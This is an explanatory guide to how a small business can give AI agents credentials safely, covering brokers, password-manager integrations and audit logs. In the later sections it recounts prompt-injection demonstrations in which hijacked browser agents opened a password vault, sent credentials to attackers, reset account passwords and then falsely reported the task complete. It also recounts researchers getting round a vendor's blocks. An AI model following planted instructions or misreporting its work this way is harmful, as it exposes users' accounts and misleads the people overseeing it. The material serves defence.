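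### Proxies and the three models of CB4A

With a proxy, the agent sends its request without the service's key. The proxy checks who is asking, adds the key, forwards the request and returns the response. The agent still needs a token for the proxy, but anyone who steals that token can use it only at the proxy, and only for requests the proxy permits.

Hartman's Credential Broker for Agents, or CB4A, treats the proxy as one of three models.

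| Model | What the agent receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A, proxy | The service's answer | Slower requests, and none at all if the proxy fails |
| B, minting | A new token that lasts seconds or minutes | The service must be able to issue such tokens |
| C, wrapping | The real key, which the broker schedules for revocation | The key keeps working if the revocation fails |

Hartman says the proxy provides the strongest isolation but recommends minting as the main method. Large cloud providers and GitHub can already issue temporary tokens, and a broker that only issues them doesn't have to carry all the traffic. CB4A falls back on the proxy for services that can't issue such tokens or check DPoP signatures. Hartman discourages wrapping except for old services with no alternative.

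That preference makes sense for a company with thousands of agents. But Pellworth's bookkeeping agent might send the payment processor only a few dozen requests a day, so a slight delay hardly matters and a proxy would be the better choice. It can read each request and refuse, say, any refund over $200. Writing that rule requires learning the format of the processor's requests. The proxy should also refuse requests to create new keys, because the response would give the agent a new secret.

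CB4A's most useful idea is to separate the part that decides from the part that holds secrets. With minting, a request goes through these steps:

1. The agent proves its identity and sends a signed request that names the service, the action and the time it needs.
2. The deciding part compares the request with written rules and the agent's usual behavior, and asks a person if the risk tier requires it. It can't open the vault.
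3. If the answer is yes, the deciding part signs its decision and sends it to the delivering part.
4. The delivering part checks that signature, takes the real credential from the vault, uses it to obtain a short-lived token, and erases the credential from its memory. It can't approve anything.
5. The agent uses the token at the service. It can't renew the token and has to make a new request.

An attacker who takes over the deciding part gets no secrets, but one who also controls an agent could approve that agent's requests. A takeover of the delivering part is more dangerous. Hartman gives this threat the highest rating and accepts that the real credential must be in memory briefly while the broker obtains a token. For one person running agents on a workstation, the draft puts all the parts on that machine and describes the trust model as identical to a large company's. That is hard to accept,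 because anyone with administrator rights on the machine would control both the deciding and delivering parts.

A broker also fails if the agent can bypass it, for example with a key left in an old .env file. Hartman recommends blocking direct network connections from the agent to the services behind the broker, because a hijacked agent won't choose to use the broker.

CB4A's header mentions a "Network Working Group", but the standards body lists Hartman's draft without a working group or any other stream. A product that advertises "CB4A compliance" would therefore follow one person's proposal rather than a standard.

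### Does a broker put every secret in one place?

The main objection to brokers is that an attacker who breaks into one can get every credential it holds. Both critics and supporters of brokers can cite LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway that passes requests from a company's programs to AI providers. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Sonatype researchers, who note that software in this position often has access to API keys and other sensitive settings.

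On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public store for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes. Their code searched each machine for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud logins and database passwords, and sent them to the attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) adds that the second version ran whenever any Python program started, whether or not it used LiteLLM.

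Estimates of the loss differ. Hartman gives more than 300 GB of compressed data and about 500,000 corporate identities. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock examined a stolen 153 GB archive and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. Hudson Rock's figures are safer to quote because they describe a specific archive.

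The March attack supports the objection less than it seems to. LiteLLM says customers who ran its official proxy image, a ready-made package of the gateway, were not affected. The malware collected whatever it found on developers' machines and build servers, where credentials sit in the scattered files and variables that a broker is meant to remove.

A second attack, in October, fits the objection better. This time the malicious release also reached the official images. Help Net Security reports that the malware tried to take stored credentials from the gateway's own database. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces the attack to a master key for an internal tool that ran the company's agents. LiteLLM had exposed the key in a file by mistake in May, then removed the file without revoking the key. Users downloaded the malicious package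 about 49,000 times.

The October attack also shows how separate controls can fail together. The attacker used one engineer's account to change the release process, another's to approve the release and a third's to delete records. LiteLLM believes the access tokens for these accounts came from its own gateway's logs. It had seen Claude Code include users' GitHub tokens in the body of messages, and a gateway that logs whole messages stores those tokens too. CB4A's two parts would have the same weakness if their keys ended up in the same log.

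The reply to the objection is that the secrets have to be stored somewhere, and an agent's machine is a worse place than a broker. The agent reads strangers' text and runs strangers' code, while a broker doesn't need to do either. The earlier arithmetic gives a rough comparison. With separate vaults and a 5% yearly chance of a takeover for each agent, Pellworth could expect about 0.65 leaked credentials a year. If a broker held all 12 credentials and the agents held none, the expected number would be 12 times the broker's yearly chance of compromise. At a 1% chance, that is 0.12 a year, and it would be higher than with separate vaults only if the broker's chance of compromise exceeded about 5.4%.

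A compromised broker, though, would leak the bank password along with everything else on the same day, and an average doesn't show that worst case. Pellworth could keep the bank password out of the broker. It should also run an exact, tested version of the broker software, since the bad images in October carried tags such as "latest" and "main-stable". Waiting a few days before each routine update would have avoided both attacks, because the bad releases were online for less than three hours. Urgent security fixes shouldn't wait that long.

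### Misuse without theft

None of these methods stops an agent from misusing access it is supposed to have. Even the proxy will add the key to a request for a fraudulent refund if its rules allow the request. Surapani and colleagues argue that security depends on whether the right person authorized this particular action in this context, and that holding a valid credential doesn't establish this.

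The designers of the stronger methods acknowledge that risks remain. Hartman warns that someone could cause significant damage with even a short-lived token, and Ganesan warns that an attacker could still misuse the services an agent is allowed to use. Risks also remain when a password manager fills in a website's login form. Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over* points out that an agent that never sees the password can still order the wrong product.

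Short token lifetimes help little here. At one refund a second, a 60-second token allows 60 refunds. A daily refund limit at the payment processor, or a rule in the proxy, would reduce the loss much more than a shorter lifetime.

Pellworth doesn't need the strongest method everywhere. For its APIs and command-line tools, the following would be reasonable.

| Credential | Delivery |
|---|---|
| Accounting token | A short-lived OAuth token, which the accounting tool keeps out of the model context |
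| Payment-processor key | A proxy that refuses large refunds and requests for new keys |
| Search key | The search tool fetches it from the vault for each call |
| Code-host token | A temporary token for the shop's repository only |
| Package-registry token | A publishing job on GitHub Actions fetches it, and the coding agent never has it |
| Server key | A deployment job fetches it in the same way |
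| Cloud key | Temporary keys from the cloud provider, limited to the shop's storage |

A long-lived credential is needed to create the coding agent's temporary tokens. It should stay under the developer's user account, which the agent can no longer read. The search tool still depends on a stored vault token. Pellworth can accept this because the token gives access only to the research agent's few credentials and expires after four weeks.

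## Signing an agent in to websites

A proxy can add a key to an API request because the request has a fixed place for it. Many websites have no API and are designed for a person who types a password into a form, copies a one-time code from a phone and, increasingly, confirms with a passkey. An agent can log in to these sites only by operating a browser, and the real password has to appear in the page. The agent's access is also hard to limit. Pellworth's accounting token covers invoices and ledgers, but a website password usually gives access to everything in the account.

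People tend to handle agent logins badly. *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* (Wang, 2025) describes agents that stop at the login page until a human steps in, and users who avoid the interruption by giving the agent their password. Wang works for 1Password, which sells an alternative, but it is plausible that users take this shortcut.

Some companies don't want agents on their websites. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that large US banks have found agents using customers' logins, although the banks' terms may require a human to sign in. Charles Schwab has been blocking unauthorized agents, and Chase points customers to approved data-sharing providers instead.

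In August 2026 a US appeals court threw out an order that would have temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* explains that the court saw the user, not Perplexity, as the party accessing Amazon's servers. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. If other courts reason the same way, Pellworth is likely to bear more responsibility than the agent maker when an agent breaks a supplier's terms.

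### How 1Password for Claude fills in a login

1Password for Claude, which launched as a beta in July 2026, lets Anthropic's agent sign in to a website without reading the password. It needs a Mac and both companies' desktop apps and browser extensions (Help Net Security, *Claude can now sign into websites with 1Password without exposing your credentials*, 2026). On business plans, someone has to turn it on in both 1Password and Claude.

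Suppose Pellworth's bookkeeping agent runs in Claude on the office manager's Mac. According to 1Password, a login then goes through these steps:

1. Pairing. The Claude app asks once to connect. 1Password uses the operating system's code-signing checks to confirm that Anthropic published the app, and the manager approves the connection for one 1Password account.

2. Session identity. Whenever a new agent session starts, the Claude app names it and 1Password issues keys for it. Every request must prove possession of those keys, and no session can see credentials released to another.

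3. Request. At the login page, the agent describes what it wants and can add a short reason. 1Password treats all of this as unverified. It uses the description only to find matching entries, and displays it as plain text so that it can't imitate a 1Password button.

4. Approval. The 1Password app shows the manager the matching entry. She can approve it, swap it, add others or refuse, and she confirms with her fingerprint.

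5. Delivery. The app encrypts the chosen entry and sends it to 1Password's browser extension through a relay that can't read it. The extension keeps the entry encrypted in memory and never writes it to disk.

6. Filling. The agent stops reading the page. The extension fills in the login only if the page matches a website saved in the entry, then submits the form and checks that the submission went through.

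7. Result. If the submission succeeded, the password has left the page by the time the agent looks again. If it failed, the extension clears the fields first. The agent learns only whether the login worked.

8. Disposal. The extension destroys its copy when the agent signals that the task is complete or the browser closes, and after nine hours in any case.

The agent can also see the title, username and saved websites of each approved entry, but not the password or the code.

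The address check in step 6 is the best part of the design. Ahmed and colleagues found that agents rarely check the destination, but here ordinary software compares the addresses, so a convincing fake page can't affect the result. A person can still undo this protection. 1Password tells users to correct the web address saved in an entry if the right login doesn't appear. But the right login also doesn't appear on a fake page, and a manager in a hurry might change the entry to match the fake page's address. At Pellworth, a missing login should be a reason to check the address bar before editing the entry.

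The nine-hour limit is long. If the password manager approves a login at 9:00 and the agent never signals that it has finished, the extension can keep the credential until 18:00. One approval can also cover several entries. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes this as a feature, since Claude can work across several sites in one task without asking for logins again. Fewer prompts may reduce approval fatigue, but each extra entry is another account a hijacked session could open, so the password manager should release only the credentials the task needs.

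She also has to be at her Mac to approve, so the method is no use for jobs that run overnight.

In October 2026, 1Password (2026) announced versions for other agents, including Meta's Muse, OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and Grok Bot. These are starting with individual and family accounts, and 1Password warns that how often a person has to approve access may vary between integrations. Pellworth shouldn't assume that another agent follows the eight steps above.

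### The risks that 1Password accepts

1Password lists several risks that the design doesn't remove. Malicious software running under the same Mac user account as the password manager can interfere with it. After pairing, 1Password relies on the Claude app to identify its sessions correctly, although a compromised app would still need the manager's approval for each password release. Once the form is submitted, the website and any script on the page have the password. 1Password also can't control what the agent does after signing in.

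Scripts may pose a greater risk when an agent signs in than when a person does. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes a tool in Claude's Chrome extension that runs code inside any open page. 1Password says that the agent stops reading during the fill, but its security documentation doesn't discuss code that the agent ran on the page beforehand. This omission is worth asking about, though it doesn't demonstrate an attack. At the launch, The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* also treated resistance to prompt injection as an open question.

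### What an agent receives from Bitwarden's SDK

Bitwarden's Agent Access SDK, a toolkit for developers, also requires a person to approve each release of a credential. According to Bitwarden's *Stop giving AI agents the keys to everything*, the user first pairs the agent with Bitwarden. For each credential, the agent sends a separate encrypted request, which the user approves at the command line. The tool then puts the credential into the environment variables of a new program, which does the work.

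Releasing one credential is much safer than opening a vault, but the program that receives it gets the real password and can leak it like any other environment variable. The SDK's command-line tool can also return the username, password and current one-time code as plain text for the agent to type in. Bitwarden's *Shadow AI agents are already in your organization* says a credential is "never exposed in plaintext". This is true inside the encrypted tunnel, but not necessarily once the credential reaches the agent.

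The SDK isn't ready for Pellworth. In May, *How Bitwarden helps secure Agentic AI access to your credentials* (Babcock, 2026) described it as an alpha version to test with sample data. A browser extension is planned. Bitwarden's MCP server, a separate product, lets an assistant retrieve passwords directly from the vault. Babcock strongly recommends using the server with a model that runs on the user's own machines.

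Browser Use hosts browser agents. Its server can type a 1Password secret into a page when the agent asks for it by an alias, but only on domains the user has allowed. This keeps the password out of the task's text, but the company warns that once the password is typed, it is available to the page and to anything with access to the browser.

| Method | What the agent receives | Could it read the password? | Who approves |
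|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password for Claude | Title, username, saved websites, success or failure | The design is meant to prevent it | A person, for each request |
| Bitwarden SDK, secret passed to a program | A program that holds the secret | Yes, if the program prints it | A person, for each credential |
| Bitwarden SDK, text output | Username, password and code | Yes | A person, for each credential |
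| Browser Use, alias | The alias | Possibly, from the page | Whoever sets up the run |

### A calendar invitation and an open vault

Filling in credentials carefully does little to protect them if the agent can open the vault itself. Zenity (2026) published a demonstration of this on March 3, 2026, using Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* gives the details.

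In the demonstration, the user asked Comet to handle a meeting invitation in which the researchers had planted instructions. Comet opened the user's vault on 1Password's website, revealed a stored login and sent the username and password to the researchers. It then reported that the task was complete. In a second version, Comet also changed the 1Password account's password and sent out the details needed to sign in from another device, which was enough to take over the whole vault.

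The attack worked without a conventional software flaw. Comet merged the planted text with the user's request, as agents often do. In the configuration the researchers tested, 1Password's extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and automatically signed the browser in to the web vault. The address check offered no protection, because the agent was on 1Password's real website.

Zenity Labs told both companies on November 3, 2025. Three weeks later, 1Password concluded that the behavior wasn't a vulnerability in its product, and it published an advisory in January. Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, call the problem an ecosystem-level risk and note that nobody broke the encryption and that the extension can't export a whole vault at once. That limit offers only partial protection, because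 an agent inside the web vault can open entries one after another. 1Password added a setting that turns off automatic sign-in, and users can require confirmation before the extension fills in a login.

Perplexity improved its detection of planted instructions, made Comet ask for confirmation more often, and let users block the agent from chosen websites. Zenity Labs considers blocking websites the strongest measure, because it works whatever the agent has read, and it would have stopped the entire attack. But users had to turn it on themselves, as they did with both of 1Password's settings. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* warned that anyone who kept the default settings remained exposed.

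Perplexity did impose one block for all users, after a related attack in which Comet read files on the user's computer. Zenity bypassed it twice, each time by a route the block didn't cover. The bypasses involved local files rather than the vault, but they show how hard it is to list every forbidden route in advance.

An outside researcher later found that 1Password's automatic sign-in feature trusted more of the company's web addresses than necessary, including some with marketing content on other firms' platforms. This adds to the case against automatic sign-in, though 1Password has narrowed the list of trusted addresses and knows of no attack that exploited the extra ones.

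An agent should not operate a browser in which a vault is open, but 1Password for Claude works only when the vault is unlocked. It relies on Agentic Mode, which hides the extension's controls in the tab the agent is using and keeps unapproved entries out of reach. This is much safer than Comet's setup, but Pellworth should still turn off automatic sign-in. To check that this worked, the manager can open 1Password's website in the agent's browser profile, where she should have to enter her password.

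A stricter option is a separate user account on the Mac, where the 1Password app is signed in only to a 1Password account that holds the agent's few website logins. If the vault did open, the agent would find nothing else there. The manager would have to switch users to approve each login, which may be too much trouble for a supplier's invoices.

### What the agent can do once it is signed in

After login, the session cookie normally lets the agent's browser do everything the account can do. The extension deletes the password within nine hours, but this doesn't end the session, which the website may keep open for weeks.

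An attacker who controls the agent therefore doesn't need the password. In another demonstration by Zenity, a user asked Claude in Chrome to summarize an inbox that contained one malicious email. The attack copied the user's Gmail, shared the entire Google Drive, and took over Slack, X and Claude accounts by having the agent reset their passwords. It worked even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting. 1Password for Claude requires the Claude in Chrome extension, so Pellworth can't treat safe password filling as protection against a hijacked agent.

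The most useful precaution is a restricted account on the website. If the supplier lets Pellworth add a user who can only view invoices, a hijacked agent can't place an order. Many small websites don't offer restricted accounts, and in those cases Pellworth has to judge whether it is safe to give the agent the full account.

The agent should also have its own browser profile, with no other sessions in it. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the Comet assistant's tools connect the cookies and browsing data on a user's machine with Perplexity's servers, so an attacker might use them to extract private data from signed-in sessions. A separate profile might expose only the session on the supplier's website, while the manager's everyday profile could also expose her email, bank and accounting software.

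When the agent signs out at the end, the website should cancel the session, but some sites only delete the cookie from the browser, which leaves any stolen copy working. Closing the tab usually doesn't cancel the session. Where a website lists its active sessions, the manager can check that the agent's session is no longer listed.

The website should require fresh authentication for payments, new payees and password changes. Asking for the password again isn't enough, because in Zenity's takeover of the 1Password account, the unlocked extension supplied the current password when the agent changed it. The check must rely on something the agent can't produce. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece, suggests a passkey tap or a biometric check for high-risk actions and an ordinary signed-in session for routine ones. This division is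 sensible, but the website, not Pellworth, decides whether to use it.

### One-time codes and passkeys

A one-time code protects an account because a thief needs both the password and the device that generates the codes. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of getting each, independently. The chance of getting both is 0.25%. If the password and the seed that generates the codes are stored together where the agent can read them, a single theft yields both, and the chance rises to 5%.

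In that arrangement, the code still stops someone who guessed the password or found it in an old leak. But it no longer protects against a compromise of the agent, which is the case Pellworth worries about most.

Vendors encourage storing the password and the code seed together because it lets agents work unattended. Browser Use offers "zero-touch login", which fills in both the password and the code through a 1Password service account. AWS tells users of one of its testing agents to put the code seed in the same stored secret as the password. That is reasonable for a test account with invented data. But Pellworth has done the same with its bank login, keeping both the password and the seed in the bookkeeping vault. The manager should have the bank issue a new seed, keep that seed only on her phone, and change the password.

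1Password for Claude is an intermediate case. The entry may contain both factors, but the agent sees neither, and the password manager adds a fingerprint check. The website doesn't require that check, so somebody who stole the entry could sign in from another machine without it.

Login codes sent by email are risky when an agent can read the mailbox. Researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, planted instructions in a Reddit post that led Perplexity's Comet browser to fetch a one-time password from Gmail and disclose it. Perplexity said it had fixed the flaw, but Brave could still exploit it weeks later, according to Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity's Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*. Pellworth's bookkeeping agent reads the office mailbox, so it has the second factor for any website that emails codes there. Those codes should go to the manager's phone instead.

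Passkeys don't work with 1Password for Claude, and 1Password warns that sites with a "sign in with Google" button may not work as intended. It is safer to give the agent a second, restricted user with a password than to switch the manager's own account from a passkey back to a password, which would remove her protection against fake login pages. She can then keep the passkey on the main account, where it protects the actions that the agent should never take.

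### A supplier login from request to sign-out

Pellworth's glaze supplier now posts invoices on its customer website instead of emailing them. The website has no API, but its terms allow automated use. The bookkeeping agent isn't allowed to create credentials, so the manager sets up its access.

She asks the supplier for a second user that can view and download invoices but can't order goods or change the delivery address. Password resets for this user go to her own email address, which no agent reads. She saves the password, the code seed and the exact sign-in address in 1Password, in a new vault that the agent's service account can't open. If she used the bookkeeping vault, the agent could bypass the approval prompt by fetching the password directly. Keeping both factors in one entry is acceptable here because the account can only view and download invoices.

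1. On Monday at 10:00 the manager asks the agent to download November's invoices. The agent opens the supplier's website in its own browser profile, where no other site is signed in.

2. At the login page, the agent asks 1Password for the supplier login. The manager compares the address bar with the saved entry, makes sure that the prompt shows the restricted user and nothing else, and approves it with her fingerprint.

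3. The agent stops reading while the extension fills in the password, and the code when the site asks for it. The agent learns that the login succeeded, and the browser now holds a session cookie.

4. The agent downloads four invoices. One contains a notice that the supplier's bank details have changed. That may be true, or it may be fraud, and nothing about the login helps to tell the difference. The agent reports the notice, and the manager phones the supplier on a number she already has.

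5. The agent clicks "sign out" and reports the task complete, at which point the extension destroys its copy of the login. The manager reloads the invoice page in the agent's profile and should see the login form. If she sees invoices instead, the session is still open, and she ends it in the supplier's account settings.

The login could also have failed at step 3, for instance if the supplier had forced a password change. The extension would then have cleared the form, and the agent might have tried the "forgot password" link to finish its task. The reset message would have gone to the manager, who could decide whether to use it.

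## What each log records about an agent's login

The bookkeeping agent's visit to the glaze supplier's website left records in several places. 1Password may have a record that the manager released the login, and the supplier may have one of the sign-in and the four downloads. The transcript of the agent's session contains the manager's request and the agent's tool calls. At services where staff sign in through the company's identity provider, the provider also has a record.

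| Record | What it can prove | Typical fields | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault's log | The vault released a secret to an account | Time, vault account, item, action, IP address | What happened to the secret afterwards |
| Identity provider's log | An account tried to sign in, and whether it succeeded | Time, account, application, IP address, result | Services with their own passwords, and everything after sign-in |
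| Service's own log | An account did something in the service | Time, account or key, action, what changed | Who was using a shared or borrowed account |
| Agent's transcript | What people asked for and what the agent tried | Messages, tool calls, tool output | Programs the agent started, and use of a stolen credential elsewhere |

Only the transcript regularly contains the reason for a login, but the model's summary of its work is poor evidence. In the calendar-invitation attack on Comet, the agent sent the researchers a password and then reported that the task was complete. The tool calls are more reliable because ordinary software records them as it executes them.

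### 1Password's three event types

1Password's Events API lets other programs collect a company's 1Password activity. 1Password divides this activity into three types:

- Audit events are mostly administrative changes, such as adding a service account, revoking its token or changing who can open a vault.
- Item usages are the occasions when someone opens, fills in, copies or changes an item in a shared vault.
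- Sign-in attempts are attempts to sign in to 1Password itself, with the cause of any failure. They don't include sign-ins to the bank or any other website.

Item usage records are the most useful type for an agent with its own vault account. 1Password's *Retrieves events for each usage of an item* gives the record format, which includes the time, the vault and item, the action, the user's name and email address, the app, the IP address and a rough location. It has no field for the task, the agent's session or the website where the secret was going. The only user types are "user" and "external_user", so the field doesn't show whether the user is a program. Pellworth should make one test read with the research agent's service account to see how the account appears in the record.

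The records identify vaults and items by long codes. 1Password encrypts their names on the customer's devices, so the event data doesn't reveal them. That helps if someone steals the log, but Pellworth has to add each item's code to its inventory, or nobody will know which credential a record refers to.

1Password distinguishes 11 actions, and several of the names are misleading.

| Action | Typical cause | What it doesn't prove |
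|---|---|---|
| fill | The app or browser extension fills in a login | That the website accepted it |
| server-fetch | A command-line tool opens an item, or someone opens it on 1Password's website | That anyone used the secret |
| reveal | Someone displays a password | That anyone copied it |
| secure-copy | Someone copies a field | Where they pasted it |
| server-update | Someone edits, archives or deletes an item, or marks it as a favorite | That the password changed |
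| share | Someone shares a link to an item, but also duplicates or moves one | That the item left the company |
| export | Someone exports the account's data (one record per item) or downloads a file | Where the exported data went |

A tool that fetches a password through the command line should produce a "server-fetch" entry. The list has no separate action for a login that 1Password for Claude fills in, so the manager should check which action was logged for Monday's visit to the supplier.

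Records can also arrive late, because the app sends usage data to 1Password's server only when it syncs, and some uses don't trigger a sync. A larger gap is that item-usage records don't cover private vaults. If an agent uses an employee's 1Password account to open a login in the employee's private vault, the records won't include it.

For a monthly check, the service account usage report is easier to read than the raw events. According to 1Password, the report shows how many vaults and items the account can access, where the account has accessed items, when it last did so and what it did. 1Password warns that the report includes only vaults that the person creating it has permission to manage. If the office manager doesn't have permission to manage the coding vault, her report on the coding agent could look empty, and she might conclude that the agent is inactive.

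The audit log, usage reports and Events API all require 1Password Business. 1Password offers a 14-day trial of the reports and audit log to Teams customers who pay it directly. But Teams customers can create service accounts, so a small company can give agents access to its vaults without having the logs to check on them. Pellworth should decide how it will get these logs before the agents start work.

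### Bitwarden and HashiCorp Vault

Bitwarden's *Event Logs* describes a similar system for the Teams and Enterprise plans, with more than 60 numbered event types. Viewing an item is event 1107, viewing its password is 1108, copying the password is 1111 and filling it in is 1114. Fetching a secret through a machine account, Bitwarden's term for a service account in its secrets manager, is event 2100. The list has codes for creating and deleting a machine account but none for giving an existing one a new access token, whereas 1Password does record new service-account tokens.

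Most Bitwarden events come from the app on the user's device, which sends them to the server every 60 seconds. The log misses events if the app loses its connection or someone modifies the app to send nothing. Bitwarden warns that its logs may therefore not meet every organization's needs for security, legal forensics or auditing. This matters especially for agents that can run commands, since a hijacked agent might be able to tamper with the app on its own machine.

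HashiCorp's *Audit devices* explains that every Vault operation is a request to the server, which logs both the request and the response under a shared identifier. The log therefore doesn't depend on reports from the user's device, and only a few administrative requests bypass it. The log also includes errors, so if the research agent requests the bank password and Vault refuses, the attempt is recorded. 1Password's item-usage actions don't include refused reads.

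Vault has no audit log until an administrator turns one on. It replaces most of the text in the log with keyed hashes, each calculated from the original text and a secret value called a salt. Nobody can read a password from its hash, but an administrator who knows a leaked password can use Vault to calculate the matching hash and then search the log for it.

Vault hashes only text, so a PIN sent as a number appears in the log unhashed. If someone turns the audit log off and on again, Vault creates a new salt, and hashing a known value no longer finds it in the old entries.

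### Microsoft Entra's records of agents

Microsoft Entra, an identity provider, has separate logs for sign-ins and for changes to the company's directory. Microsoft has added a field called agentType to both. Its value is "agenticAppInstance" for an agent's identity, "agentIDuser" for a user account that belongs to an agent, and "notAgentic" for people and ordinary programs. An agent can sign in for itself or on a person's behalf, so its sign-ins may be spread over four logs. Administrators can filter all four for agents.

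Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about how well the directory's audit log identifies agents. On one page, Microsoft tells administrators to look for agentType in that log, but in an FAQ it warns that audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default.

*Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes a test that Graeber ran for Red Canary, a security company, in May 2026. An agent took three suspicious actions, and Graeber checked what the log of each one showed.

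| Action | Did that log identify an agent? | Which IP address did it give? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a secret to the template for a different group of agents | No, it marked the agent "notAgentic" | None |
| Emailing a fake invoice on a person's behalf | Yes, and it named the person | One of Microsoft's own |
| Posting a link in Teams from the agent's user account | No | One of Microsoft's own |

The sign-in logs identified the agent and gave its real address in all three cases. Graeber could match the logs exactly for the email and the Teams message because they contained the same token identifier. The audit log had no token identifier, so Graeber had to match the first case by time and agent. This method is error-prone, especially since the audit log's timestamp for the change was 59 seconds later than the logged time of the request that caused it.

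Microsoft's agent identities were still in public preview, and the company may since have fixed the wrong label. Another problem is probably permanent. When an agent acts for a person, a second field in the sign-in record, agentSubjectType, contains "notAgentic" because the person is human. Someone looking for agent sign-ins who filters out records with that value could miss the ones where an agent acted for a person.

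Pellworth has only a few staff and little reason to buy Entra for its three agents. The tests are still a useful warning that a vendor can build special identities for agents and fail to record them in some of its own logs.

### What falls between the logs

The release of a secret doesn't prove that anyone used it. If the vault gives the research agent the trade-journal password at 9:02, the agent may sign in, or it may find the website down. A login that the vault doesn't record is more worrying. A thief who copies the password can sign in from another machine without using the vault.

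Sessions and cached secrets cause the same problem in ordinary work. Suppose the trade journal keeps sessions open for 30 days and the agent visits every hour. Over those 30 days, the agent would visit 720 times but sign in only once, and the vault would release the password only once. A tool that keeps the password in memory could sign in many times after a single release.

When two agents share a login to the office mailbox, the logs may not show which of them deleted an invoice. The IP address won't distinguish them if both work from the office network.

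When an agent logs in with a person's account, such as the developer's account at the code host, the log may not show that an agent was involved. Ganesan lists this kind of missing attribution as one of four recurring failures in incidents involving agents.

A log can also record the wrong person's name. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) describes agents that run under their maker's identity, no matter who starts them. An employee with few access rights could start such an agent, and the service's log would record the name of the colleague who made it, even if that colleague was on vacation.

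### A minimum record for each login

Pellworth can close much of this gap by keeping its own short record of each login. The log entry in CB4A, the proposed credential broker, is a good model. Hartman gives each stage its own entry, from the request through approval, issuance and use to expiry or revocation, and links the entries with a correlation number. Each entry also lists the agent and its session, the target service and action, the permitted scope and lifetime, the decision and the approver.

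The CB4A entry doesn't identify the stored credential behind a temporary token. It also contains only a hash of the agent's request, so the stated purpose is lost unless somebody keeps the request itself. Pellworth needs to know both the stored credential and the purpose, so the record below, for Monday's login to the glaze supplier, includes them.

| Field | Example | Where the value comes from |
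|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-11-30T10:04:12-05:00 | The clock on the manager's Mac |
| Agent | bookkeeping-agent | The inventory |
| Session | bk-1130-02 | The software that runs the agent |
| Responsible person | Office manager | The inventory |
| Credential | C-14, supplier login, view only | The inventory, which also has 1Password's item code |
| Target | The supplier's customer website, to view and download invoices | The address bar and the restricted user's permissions |
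| Purpose | Download November's invoices | The manager's request |
| Approver | Office manager, by fingerprint | The 1Password prompt |
| Result | Login released, sign-in succeeded, signed out at 10:11 | 1Password and the website |
| Correlation number | 7f3a0412 | The software that runs the agent |

The responsible person and the approver are the same here, but they often differ. When the research agent reads the trade-journal password, the vault approves the request automatically under its rules. CB4A records the approver as "auto" in such cases, which is better than naming a person who never saw the request.

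The purpose recorded in the log should come from the person's request. Hartman keeps the agent's explanation only as evidence for a later investigation, and Pellworth can do the same in a separate field.

The credential field must never contain the secret. An ordinary hash of the secret isn't safe either, because anyone with the log could hash millions of likely passwords and look for a match. The field can instead hold an inventory number, which reveals nothing about the secret.

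Ordinary software should also create the correlation number, because a model might repeat an old one or make one up. The number is most useful when it is sent with the request. HashiCorp Vault, for example, automatically records a header called "correlation-id". The supplier's website won't record Pellworth's number, so its entries have to be matched by time and by the restricted user, which only the agent uses. Times need a time zone, and a search should allow for a gap of a few minutes between logs.

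For the payment processor, Pellworth's proxy can write the record automatically. For the supplier's website, no single program has all ten values, so the manager has to complete the record herself. That is realistic for one login a month but not for one an hour. For frequent logins, a script could collect the values in the logs, and a person could add the purpose once per task.

### Keeping the agent away from its own log

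The coding agent could edit a log kept in its project folder, though that location would be convenient. CB4A requires storage where programs can add entries but can't change or delete them. Neither the part of the broker that makes decisions nor the part that delivers credentials has permission to alter old entries. Attackers can also delete records through a person's account, as one did with an engineer's account in the October attack on LiteLLM.

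1Password keeps its logs on its own servers, where the agent can't reach them. Business customers can also send a copy of the events to a separate system that collects logs from many products. That system needs a bearer token, which an administrator can limit to certain event types and set to expire. When the token stops working, collection stops too, possibly without anyone noticing. After each batch, 1Password returns a marker for the last record sent, so a program that saves the marker can resume from there after an interruption.

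Hash chaining makes changes to old entries visible:

1. The logging program calculates a hash of the first entry.
2. It adds that hash to the second entry and calculates a hash of the two together. Each later entry is treated the same way, so that hash *n* = H(entry *n* + hash *n* − 1).
3. To check the log, someone recalculates the hashes from the beginning. If an attacker has changed entry 40, hash 40 no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it.

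An attacker who can rewrite the whole file can also recalculate every hash or cut off the last entries, so someone has to keep a recent hash elsewhere. Ganesan's design includes the latest hash in each signed request, so every service the agent uses holds a copy. It also registers hashes with an outside service and sends a signed signal at regular intervals, so that an interruption is noticeable. Ganesan calls the result tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof because an administrator can stop the logging but will leave a gap. At Pellworth, the office manager could write down the latest hash every Friday, which would protect all entries up to that day.

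### How long to keep logs, and what to remove

A company needs to keep logs for longer than it takes to discover a problem. LiteLLM exposed its master key in May, and attackers used it in October. A company that kept logs for 30 days would have had no records from the first four months.

| Log | How long it is available |
|---|---|
| 1Password audit log | 365 days |
| 1Password usage reports | 12 months |
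| 1Password audit events through the API | 120 days |
| Bitwarden event logs | Indefinitely, with up to 367 days on view at a time |
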